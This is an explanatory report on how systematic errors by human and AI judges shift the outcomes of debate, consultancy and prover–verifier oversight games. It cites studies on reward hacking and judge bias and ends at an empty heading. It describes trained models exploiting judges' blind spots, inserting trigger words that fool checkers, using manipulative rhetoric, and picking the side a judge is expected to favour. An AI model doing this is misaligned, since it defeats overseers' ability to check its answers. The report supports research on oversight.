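# How Systematic Judge Errors Shift the Equilibria of Oversight Games

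## Oversight games and the judge they depend on

An oversight game is a way of training AI systems whose work is too hard for their supervisors to check directly. One or more systems answer a question and argue for their answers before a judge, a person or another AI model that is weaker than they are at the task. The judge's verdict decides who wins, and training rewards winning. Debate, consultancy and the prover–verifier game are the best-known forms. All of them belong to *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to keep supervision accurate when a system is more capable than its supervisor.

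This kind of training makes a player better at winning the judge's verdict, whether or not its answer is true. If the judge makes errors that a player can learn to induce, a false answer may earn the most reward.

### Why the judge is the weaker party

Suppose a company hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays based on how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has little reason to be careful wherever the layperson cannot tell the difference. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues), an account of work at OpenAI in 2019, uses this example to describe the problem with human feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and developers fit a second model to those judgments. The second model's output then serves as the reward in training. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and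 colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this process teaches the first model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

The obvious remedy, a better judge, is not available for the strongest systems. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, define a scalable oversight protocol as one that produces a training signal for a highly capable AI from the supervision of a weaker judge. Human judging is also slow and expensive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post on their team's paper of the same name, observe that a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether the code is easy to maintain. They also note that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). No person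 can read that much fast enough to supply rewards. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use the current generation of models to judge the next one.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) sets rewards directly from a judge's verdicts in RLAIF, which is RLHF with an AI model as the source of feedback. A judge model reads the exchange and votes eight times, independently, on whether the first player, Alice, has the right answer. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and her opponent, Bob, receives 0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the players to make high-reward outputs more likely. Neither the rewards nor the updates depend on the correct answer. The researchers chose mathematics because they could look up the correct answers separately and see when the judge was wrong.

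### One question in three games

One example is the question "How many prime numbers are there below 100?" The answer is 25, but a tempting wrong answer is 26, which comes from counting 91 (7 × 13) as a prime. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but lacks the patience to test them all.

In consultancy, a single player, the consultant, argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions, and the judge then accepts or rejects the answer. The consultant is rewarded if the judge accepts, while the judge aims to be right. A consultant defending 26 could present correct counts for most of the range and skip over the nineties, and the judge would have to think to ask about 91 unprompted. Michael and colleagues introduced this game as a baseline for debate, with the consultant defending the wrong answer half the time, and they describe it as a worst-case variant of RLHF.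 In *open consultancy*, the consultant picks the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats the open form as the cleaner comparison, since forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy look artificially weak. The game also arises outside the laboratory, since, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge.

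Debate adds an opponent. In the rules of Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, two agents see the question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. (The word "debate" also covers methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Those have no judge and are a different thing.)

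Their own example of a debate, about counting primes, works the same way at a small scale. Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100 and must split that total between the lower and upper halves of the range. She says 15 are below 50 and 11 are from 50 up. The true figures are 15 and 10, so Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits her 11 into 6 and 5, and Bob again challenges the upper part, where the true count is 4. After at most seven halvings, only the number 91 is left, and Alice has to call it prime. The judge finds that it is divisible by 7, and Bob wins. A false total always forces at least one false subtotal, so Alice can only move the lie. Had she said 25 and divided it honestly, Bob would have had no winning reply. The judge only had to do a little addition and test one number.

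Debate payoffs can vary by degree instead of being just win or lose. Michael and colleagues score each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge ends at 70 per cent against 30, the two debaters score −0.51 and −1.74. The judge scores the logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. This rewards honest estimates and discourages prolonging the debate unnecessarily.

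In the prover–verifier game, the judge, called the verifier, also learns. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, reward the verifier for answering a yes-or-no question correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whatever the truth, so their interests conflict only when the correct answer is "no". For example, if the question is whether there are at least 25 primes below 100, the prover can list 25 numbers and the verifier can check that they are distinct primes below 100. If the question is whether there are at least 26, every list of 26 numbers must include a repeat or a number that is not a prime below 100. A verifier that checks the whole list has the two properties that Anil and colleagues want. It is *complete*, because some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and *sound*, because no prover can convince it of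 a false one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, apply the game to language models and school mathematics, with a "sneaky" prover rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

### What counts as a solution of the game

Theorists predict what training will produce by asking which strategies are stable. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, split a debate into two phases, choosing an answer and arguing for it. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria of the arguing phase have the same expected result, so a single number can represent the whole argument. Suppose that a debater who says 25 beats one who says 26 with probability 0.8, and that debaters with the same answer win equally often. Each cell gives Alice's chance of winning, then Bob's.

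| | Bob says 25 (true) | Bob says 26 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice says 25 (true)** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Alice says 26 (false)** | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.5 |

A *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff given what the other player does. If Bob says 26, Alice's best response is 25, since 0.8 is greater than 0.5. Her best response is also 25 if Bob says 25. A strategy that is a best response to everything the opponent might do is *dominant*. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both debaters to say 25. This result depends on the 0.8, which depends on the debaters' skill and on the judge. If it were 0.4 instead, saying 26 would be dominant for both debaters.

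In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one side, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating the other's best response. In the prover–verifier game, the order of commitment strongly affects the equilibria. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound arrangements. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to infer the truth from any informative pattern in the prover's arguments, so the prover does best by sending nothing informative. If both commit at once, good equilibria exist, but so does a bad one in which the verifier ignores every message and neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

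A frozen judge, one that developers leave unchanged while the players train, also resembles a leader, because its way of judging is fixed and the players move toward their best response to it. It differs from a leader in that nobody chose its way of judging by working out how trained players would respond.

### The hope of 2018 and what it asks of the judge

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the single claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They hope that, if this is true, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium, and that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium. The 0.8 in the table illustrates this claim on a small scale.

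They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. An efficient judge who checks a single answer can handle NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check once found. With optimal play and enough rounds, debate before an efficient judge can settle anything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with limited memory, however long the computation takes. Experts believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. Debate can handle more because the debaters locate the point of dispute for the judge. If they disagree about how many primes are in a range of 2ⁿ numbers, they need only about *n* rounds to narrow the dispute to a single number.

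In that theorem, however, the judge is an algorithm that the designer may choose to suit the problem, and it never misjudges the final step. Designers have to take real judges as they are. Suppose the judge in the prime debate tests a number by looking for a smaller factor only among 2, 3 and 5. From 2 to 99, this shortcut wrongly passes three numbers, 49, 77 and 91, as prime. Alice says 25 and divides honestly. Bob disputes whichever half contains 91 until only 91 is left. Alice says that it is not prime, the judge finds that it is, and Alice loses. The answer that survives every challenge is 28. The halving procedure still narrows the dispute to one number, but Bob can use it to reach a number that the judge gets wrong.

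Irving and colleagues raise several worries of this kind themselves. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. A technical debate may depend on concepts that the judge has never met. The judge also has to give victory to a debater who refutes one point, even if the rest of the opponent's case was persuasive, which people may find unnatural. Irving and colleagues suppose that debate works above some threshold of judging ability, and they say that "whether humans are sufficient judges is an empirical question." Kovařík and Carey note that the rules of Go determine who has won, but in a debate over immigration policy, a debater with a compelling lie may beat one with the correct answer.

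### Random and systematic error

Students cannot exploit an examiner's occasional mistakes in adding up marks, because those errors are random, so studying remains the best way to get a good mark. But if the examiner gives a high mark to any essay longer than three pages, the error is systematic, and students will learn within a term to write longer essays.

If a judge's verdict is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the players do, the true side wins with probability 1 − *e* and the false side with probability *e*. Truth therefore has an advantage of 1 − 2*e*, which is positive as long as *e* is below one half. A judge who errs at random a fifth of the time gives the true side the 0.8 win probability in the table, and truth is still dominant. Random errors like these slow the players' learning but don't change which strategy they learn.

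By comparison, the judge who never tries 7 is right about 95 of the 98 numbers from 2 to 99, an error rate of about 3 per cent, yet the winning answer is false. An average error rate measured on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of an oversight game, because the players choose which cases come up. It also matters which side an error helps. Either side can exploit a weakness for long arguments, but the blind spot for 91 favours the false side.

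### Reward hacking, the general case

Exploiting a judge is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a learner gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured, without doing the intended task. In a well-known example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game steered in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course, because the items raised its score. Reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

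*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea precisely. It compares a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is what the learner receives. The pair is *hackable* if one way of behaving scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms of equal value. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2), even though its true value is lower. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible among the robot's fixed cleaning plans, so an incomplete proxy can be harmless.

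However, when the learner may also randomise among all its possible behaviours, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is safe from hacking only if it ranks every behaviour as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every behaviour. They acknowledge that this standard is strict. A proxy fails it if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward, even if training might never find that change.

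In an oversight game, the judge's verdict is the proxy and the truth of the answer is the true reward. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) place the manipulation of a judge's blind spots at the "evaluator level", separate from cruder tricks such as padding an answer and from direct tampering with tests or logs. They find the same weakness whether rewards come from people, AI judges or automatic checkers, since each is a simplified stand-in for what the designer wants. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training process prevents it. They suggest that the debating opponent might do so.

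## When a judge's errors make falsehood the winning strategy

Whether a judge's weakness hurts the honest debater depends on which debater can use it and on how strong the honest case is without it. A small payoff model, invented for this report, illustrates this with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

Two debaters disagree, and one defends the true answer. If both argue plainly, the true side wins with probability 0.5 + a, where a measures how much easier it is to defend the truth than a falsehood before this judge. The hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie is therefore the hope that a is positive. Each side may also add an exploit, meaning anything in its argument that sets off a systematic error. An exploit adds b_T to the true side's chance of winning, or b_F to the false side's. If both sides use one, the true side wins with probability 0.5 + a + b_T − b_F. In the examples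 below, a starts at 0.2, so the true side wins 70 per cent of plain debates.

### Random error costs samples

Suppose the verdict flips with probability η, whatever the debaters do. A side that would have won with probability p now wins with probability p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η, which equals η + (1 − 2η)p. At η = 0.1, a win probability of 0.70 becomes 0.66. As long as η is below one half, the new probability still increases with p, so the better strategy remains better.

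The drawback is the amount of data needed. After n debates, the observed win rate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The gap between p and one half reaches two standard errors when n = 4p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)². For a = 0.2, this formula gives the following numbers of debates.

| Flip rate η | True side's win rate | Debates needed | Compared with no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 21 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 35 | 1.7 times |
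| 0.2 | 0.62 | 65 | 3.1 times |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 152 | 7.3 times |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 621 | 30 times |

When a is small, the multiplier is close to 1/(1 − 2η)². A training run makes a great many of these comparisons, so the ratios matter more than the counts.

Researchers have tested the effect of such flips in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where a program checks a model's answers against a key or runs its code. There is no opponent, and the checker takes the judge's place. In the usual algorithm, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2018) described rewards that flip at fixed rates, and in *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived how such flips affect RLVR training. The outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers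 that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. With symmetric flips, J is 1 − 2η, the same factor as above. When Rad and colleagues injected random flips into the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, the model switched from improving to getting worse at J = 0, as they had predicted. In their equations, the slowdown is proportional to 1/J rather than 1/J², because they follow the average update and leave out sampling noise.

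Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also injected random flips, drawing new ones each time the model met a problem. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks. Its late test score stayed within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards at flip rates up to 20 per cent, and was two points lower at 30 per cent. The drop became large at 40 per cent. The confidence intervals are wider than these differences, so one point is only an estimate. In these runs, each flip reversed the scores of a whole group of answers, so on average a fraction 1 − 2η of the clean signal survived, where η is the flip rate. Flipping single answers instead scrambles the ranking within a group. At a 10 per cent flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with single-answer flips, compared with 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 with none.

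Random error is sometimes more harmful than this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one Qwen model scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test after training with the rewards of 40 per cent of questions flipped, against 76 per cent without flips. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30 per cent flipped, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, with a fixed training length and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the reassuring results may be partly due to that choice.

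### Errors that either side can trigger

A judge who prefers long or confident arguments makes an error that does not depend on which side is true, so it helps whichever debater triggers it. Let b_T and b_F both be 0.25. Each cell gives the probability that the true side wins; otherwise, the false side wins.

| | False side argues plainly | False side exploits |
|---|---|---|
| **True side argues plainly** | 0.70 | 0.45 |
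| **True side exploits** | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Exploiting the judge's error is the dominant strategy for both sides, so in equilibrium both do it. The effects cancel, and the truth wins 70 per cent of the time, as before. However, an honest debater who does not exploit the error wins only 45 per cent of the time against an opponent who does. Training therefore pushes honest debaters toward the same manipulative style as dishonest ones, and the style no longer indicates which answer is wrong.

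If debaters have a word limit, every sentence spent on an exploit, such as sounding confident, displaces a sentence of evidence. Suppose that a falls from 0.2 to 0.05 when both sides exploit. The true side is still the favourite, at 55 per cent, but distinguishing its win rate from one half now takes 396 debates instead of 21. If exploits displaced all the evidence, a would fall to zero and the verdict would be a coin toss. Crowding out alone cannot make the true side's chances worse than that, because it cannot push a below zero.

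Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models to add long decimal numbers and injected systematic errors into the checker. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from about 20 to about 90 per cent. In one experiment, the checker also gave full marks to any output containing the word "Certainly", even if the answer was wrong. The model learned to open with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, but its accuracy levelled off early, since the model can't learn from comparing answers in a group once they all earn full marks. Gupta and Joshi put the plateau at 64.3 per cent, against 85.6 per cent for clean training.

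In that experiment the error never penalised a correct answer, but it did lasting damage by removing the difference in how correct and incorrect answers were judged. A debate is somewhat protected from this, unlike a single player facing a checker, because the judge must name one winner. A trick that both debaters use therefore cancels out, and any remaining evidence can still decide the result.

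### Errors that favour the false side

When the exploits differ in value but both are worth something, both sides use them, and the true side wins with probability 0.5 + a + b_T − b_F. This falls below one half once b_F − b_T exceeds a. With a = 0.2, b_T = 0.05 and b_F = 0.30, the true side wins 45 per cent of the time. The judge in the prime-counting debate who never tries dividing by 7 is an extreme case. Nobody defending the correct count can use that gap, so b_T is zero, while b_F is large enough to decide the debate.

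Random error does not move this threshold. At η = 0.1, it raises the truth's 45 per cent to 46 per cent, which is still a losing position. Truth-independent exploits do move the threshold, because they crowd out part of a and the false side's edge only has to exceed what remains. If a has shrunk to 0.05, an edge of 0.06 is enough. A judge's seemingly harmless preference for length can therefore make a small truth-correlated error decisive.

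Egashira and colleagues came close to testing the distinction when they changed the trigger word. With "python" in place of "Certainly", the model began to write what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent. To explain why the two words had such different effects, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's *conditional advantage*, which is how far, on average, the true reward of an output containing the trigger lies above or below its group's average. It is positive when the trigger tends to come with correct work and negative when it tends to come with mistakes.

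They then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Phrases that the model already used often and that had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first, because they spread with the correct work they accompanied. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared before the model could learn to use them. So an error that favours wrong answers does harm only if the learner encounters it early and often enough. With a correct checker at every tenth step, the plateaus became delays. Preventing a collapse required the correct checker at every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work.

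Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a different kind of truth-correlated error by giving the checker an answer key full of mistakes that the model itself had made earlier. For each of these questions, the checker always rewarded one particular wrong answer and rejected the right one. Earlier researchers had used a key of this kind and found little harm, but Zhu and Kang discovered that about 16 per cent of its supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed these, a model trained entirely on wrong answers scored 8 to 10 per cent lower on mathematics tests than one trained on a correct key. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 per cent when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 per cent when all were. Yet the model trained on wrong answers received more than twice as much reward on average during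 training as the one trained on the correct key, because it already tended to make the mistakes that its key rewarded.

Zhu and Kang obtained a similar result with errors that people had made. They found faulty reference answers in 372 of 600 exercises in translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the original set scored 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower than models trained on the corrected one. An algorithm designed to correct for random reward noise did not reliably help on either task, even though they gave it the true error rates on the mathematics task. They argue that random flips are a poor substitute for real errors, because a practical checker repeats its mistake when it checks the same answer again.

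The two titles, "good enough" and "destructive", therefore apply to different kinds of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye redrew their flips at every encounter, so no wrong answer was rewarded consistently, and they say that their experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang's errors did persist, but accuracy fell much less than in the "python" run, where it dropped to near zero. This may be because each wrong answer was rewarded on only one question, and no single trick worked on all of them.

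### When the first player picks its answer

So far each debater has had a fixed side. Now suppose Alice, the first player, chooses her answer and Bob argues against it. Let m = a + b_T − b_F. Alice wins with probability 0.5 + m if she gives the true answer and 0.5 − m if she gives the false one. She does better with the false answer exactly when m is negative, the same threshold as before. In the example with b_F = 0.30, she wins 45 per cent of debates with the true answer and 55 per cent with the false one, so a player trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to give the false answer.

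Alice can also choose among false answers. Most questions have one true answer and many false ones, and she needs only one for which the judge's error is large enough. If there are 50 wrong answers and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of passing the threshold, at least one passes it 64 per cent of the time. A judge who catches 98 per cent of wrong answers drawn at random can still reward a lie on most questions.

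There is some evidence that models consider the judge when choosing a side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first recorded four language models' views on moral dilemmas and contested questions, and kept the 145 on which those views were stable. Before a debate or a consultancy, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's view and asked the model which side it wanted to defend. The models tended to choose the side they expected the judge to favour.

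The judge in fact had no such outlook. It was another language model, which Carro and colleagues had told to be objective. The models were also more persuasive when they defended what they believed. In the payoff model's terms, they gave up part of their a to gain a b that did not exist. The experiment involved no training, and its questions have no agreed right answers, so it cannot show models choosing falsehoods. It does show that a description of the judge is enough to make a model argue against its own view.

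### Where the truth's advantage comes from

The payoff model assumes the value of a, whereas Kovařík and Carey derive the outcome of a debate from what the judge can take in. They find that the truth can lose its advantage even when the judge is unbiased.

In Kovařík and Carey's general model, the debaters know the state of the world and the judge does not. After the arguments, the judge can run one easy test, such as looking up a single fact. A function τ measures how far an answer is from the truth. They call a debate *truth promoting* if every equilibrium leads to an answer with τ = 0 in every possible world. If the winning answer can be off by at most ε, the debate is ε-truth promoting.

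Most of the proofs are for a simple version, the *feature debate*. The world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the correct answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. An argument reveals one feature, and each debater has N turns. Debaters do not lie about features, because the judge could test the disputed one. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, but ignores that the debaters select what to reveal. A debater scores better the closer the judge's final estimate is to its own answer and the further it is from the opponent's.

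If the true answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth promoting, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, this is no longer guaranteed. The error can reach 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and it averages one half for some questions.

Kovařík and Carey describe three ways this happens. Some questions are unfair. Suppose all five steps of a plan must be sound for the plan to be sound, and they are, but each debater has only three turns. The honest debater presents three good steps while the opponent talks about something else. A judge who gives each unseen step a 50% chance of being sound then gives the plan a one in four chance. Other questions are unstable, such as whether a machine has an odd or even number of faulty parts, where the last part inspected can always reverse the answer. Others allow stalling. A dishonest debater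 raises an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution, the honest debater has to spend a turn presenting the solution, and this repeats until the judge runs out of patience. On questions like these, *a* can be zero or negative, and the false side needs no exploit.

They also suggest that a feature debate is probably far from truth promoting if swapping the order of arguments changes the payoffs a lot. The last speaker in such a debate has an advantage whenever the order matters, and the size of that advantage sets a lower limit on how far wrong the debate can go. Carro and colleagues found a significant advantage for the second speaker in debates where that speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying.

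Kovařík and Carey suggest modeling a biased judge as one with distorted starting probabilities and calculating the payoffs from the resulting beliefs, but they prove no theorems about such judges. They warn that the failures they found in worst-case worlds "might become the norm with a biased judge."

One of their special cases shows what such a distortion would do. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, and each debater presents its strongest pieces. Suppose the judge should begin at even odds and the evidence in the debate favours the truth by 4 to 1. An unbiased judge ends 80 per cent sure of the truth. A judge who begins at 10 to 1 against the truth ends at odds of 4 to 10, or 29 per cent sure of it, and the false side wins.

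If the same prejudice favours the true answer on another question, the judge ends at 40 to 1 for the truth. A bias toward familiar claims can thus be uncorrelated with truth across all questions and still favour either the truth or the falsehood on each one. Players who choose their answers question by question can exploit it wherever it favours the falsehood. The effect of a fixed prejudice like this shrinks as more good evidence comes in. If the judge instead gives too much weight to a certain kind of argument, the error recurs with every argument of that kind, and a longer debate may make it worse.

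### Error rates measured before training

The threshold depends on a, b_T and b_F, none of which can be determined from a judge's overall error rate. For example, Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every answer written in English, so at the start of training it was wrong about nearly all correct answers. This only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other found a way to fool the language-identification program. In a different experiment, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct. When it accepted errors in both directions, accuracy plateaued. When it accepted only answers that were too high, or only answers that were too low, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse because all its mistakes pushed the model in the same direction.

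Errors that nobody planted can also be fairly harmless if the model cannot trigger them at will. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming tests that persistently let some bad programs through, and reports that close to half of the reward leaked this way went to genuinely wrong code. According to Gupta and Joshi, leaky tests on a common programming benchmark raised the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and the amount of wrongly accepted code did not grow over 800 training steps. They conclude from their survey that an error's harm depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it.

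Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained small models on medical, legal and financial questions using ordinary language models as judges, with their natural mistakes rather than injected errors. They measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed with those of three leading models, then had the same three models grade the results of training. One inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, came within about one percentage point of the best judge on average and cost about 99 per cent less than grading with the leading models. This is reassuring about the errors that cheap judges happen to make, but the researchers did not specifically test for biases that a model could learn to exploit.

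Agreement with the leading models helped identify very poor judges. The judge with the lowest agreement on the hard medical questions left the smallest model scoring well below where it had started. Agreement was much less useful for telling better judges apart. On the same questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had almost identical agreement scores, about 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model trained with Gemma as its judge was among the best in the study, while the copy of Qwen3 8B trained with Qwen3 8B as its judge scored lower than it had before training.

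## Which systematic errors human and AI judges make

The payoff model used made-up numbers for b_T and b_F, the gains to the true and the false side from a judge's weakness. Researchers have begun to measure such gains in real judges. Most studies use arguments written on request, before any player has trained against the judge. Many also test only one side's gain, which leaves the kind of error unclear.

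### Rhetoric before human judges

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge debates about four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges had not read the story. Each side gave an account of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal, under instructions not to invent evidence.

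Each story had one plain debate. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four weaknesses: anchoring (giving too much weight to whatever comes first), a preference for length, a tendency to overlook logical fallacies, and respect for technical language. They left the other side's speeches unchanged. They made two versions for each combination of story, weakness and side, which gave 64 manipulated debates and 68 debates in total.

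The analysis covers 369 people, who judged one debate each. On average, a manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, and each is based on about 75 people, too few to rank the manipulations.

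Liu and colleagues gave the style to the true and false sides equally often, so any extra benefit to one side cancels out of the average. If they had given it only to the false side, verdicts would have moved away from the truth, but the experiment could not have shown whether the style would help a true claim just as much. In the payoff model, the 8.6 points are an estimate of the average of b_T and b_F, which is good evidence of a truth-independent error. But the threshold for lying depends on the difference b_F − b_T, which the analysis does not estimate because it fits one effect for both sides.

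In the plain debates, only about half of the 72 judges picked the culprit, so a, the truth's advantage in plain debate, was almost zero to begin with. This is partly because the researchers chose, as the culprit's rival, the innocent suspect whom the stories' readers had most often thought guilty.

Judges were also right more often when the true side spoke first (63 per cent) than when it spoke second (41 per cent). Liu and colleagues treat this as an advantage for the first speaker, the opposite of what Carro and colleagues found with AI judges. However, the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the stories in which it spoke first may have been easier.

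The main result, 8.6 points, covers only manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge. Six AI models judged every debate before any person did, and the researchers kept a manipulation only if it moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and none away from it. They regenerated the others until those passed too. Ordinary wordiness or jargon may therefore have a smaller effect. But the figure is not an upper limit, because a debater in training would also keep whatever worked, and would have many more attempts against the actual judge. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so a judge who moved toward them may have been responding to evidence.

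Only about 30 per cent of judges correctly identified the manipulated side. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48 versus 63 per cent), although people who have already rejected a side may also be more willing to call it biased. Familiarity with the particular weakness made no difference.

### Trust in a model that is usually right

A judge may also favor an answer because of who gave it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a study of people who knew that a model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, and give more weight to, information that fits one's existing beliefs.

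Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) started from an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model did alone. In the conference version of their paper, they reanalysed the conversations from that experiment. On factual exam questions, people who ended up right had taken fewer turns with the model (4.5 on average) than people who ended up wrong (5.6), and those who never consulted it did best. This is consistent with a simple strategy of answering when you know and otherwise accepting what the model says. That strategy combines the person's knowledge with the model's but catches none of the model's mistakes, and it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. The pattern does not prove that people used this strategy, since people also tend to have longer conversations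 about hard questions. The researchers found no such pattern on questions about long stories.

In the first of their own studies, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban after talking to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, or 75 per cent. The participants were right 71 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying the model's direct answers.

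Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They followed the model less, with the odds they gave to its answer rising about threefold on average, compared with fivefold for the others. When the model was wrong, they were more accurate than people who had not seen the arguments, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. But this comparison was exploratory, and the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. The overall difference in accuracy, 73 against 69 per cent, was not significant. People who had seen both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities.

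The second study gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. Experts thought most of these suggestions were unlikely to lead a non-expert to the right answer. Accuracy was 73 per cent with the suggestions and 74 per cent without. Ten people who worked without any AI reached 73 per cent.

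After searching, both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues offered later participants a $15 bonus for each right answer, but this did not remove the effect.

A judge who trusted the model enough to accept every answer would be right 75 per cent of the time in these studies, but the verdicts would be uncorrelated with the truth. The judge would accept every right answer and every wrong one, so J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, would be zero. A model trained on such verdicts may drift away from 75 per cent accuracy.

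In consultancy, the judge's trust in the model is a truth-independent error, because it helps whatever the model says. It looks favourable to the truth only while the model is mostly right. In a debate between two copies of one model, this trust helps neither side unless the judge knows or guesses which answer the model would give unprompted. The debater defending that answer then has an advantage, which Recchia and colleagues call an "implicit consultancy" effect. On the questions that the model gets wrong, which are the ones oversight exists for, that debater is always on the false side, so the same trust is a truth-correlated error.

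The people in both studies did not trust the model blindly, since they moved less toward its answer when it was wrong than when it was right. The first study cannot show how much of this difference came from people spotting faults, because in some conversations GPT-3.5 abandoned its wrong answer and argued for the right one.

### Length, order and style in AI judges

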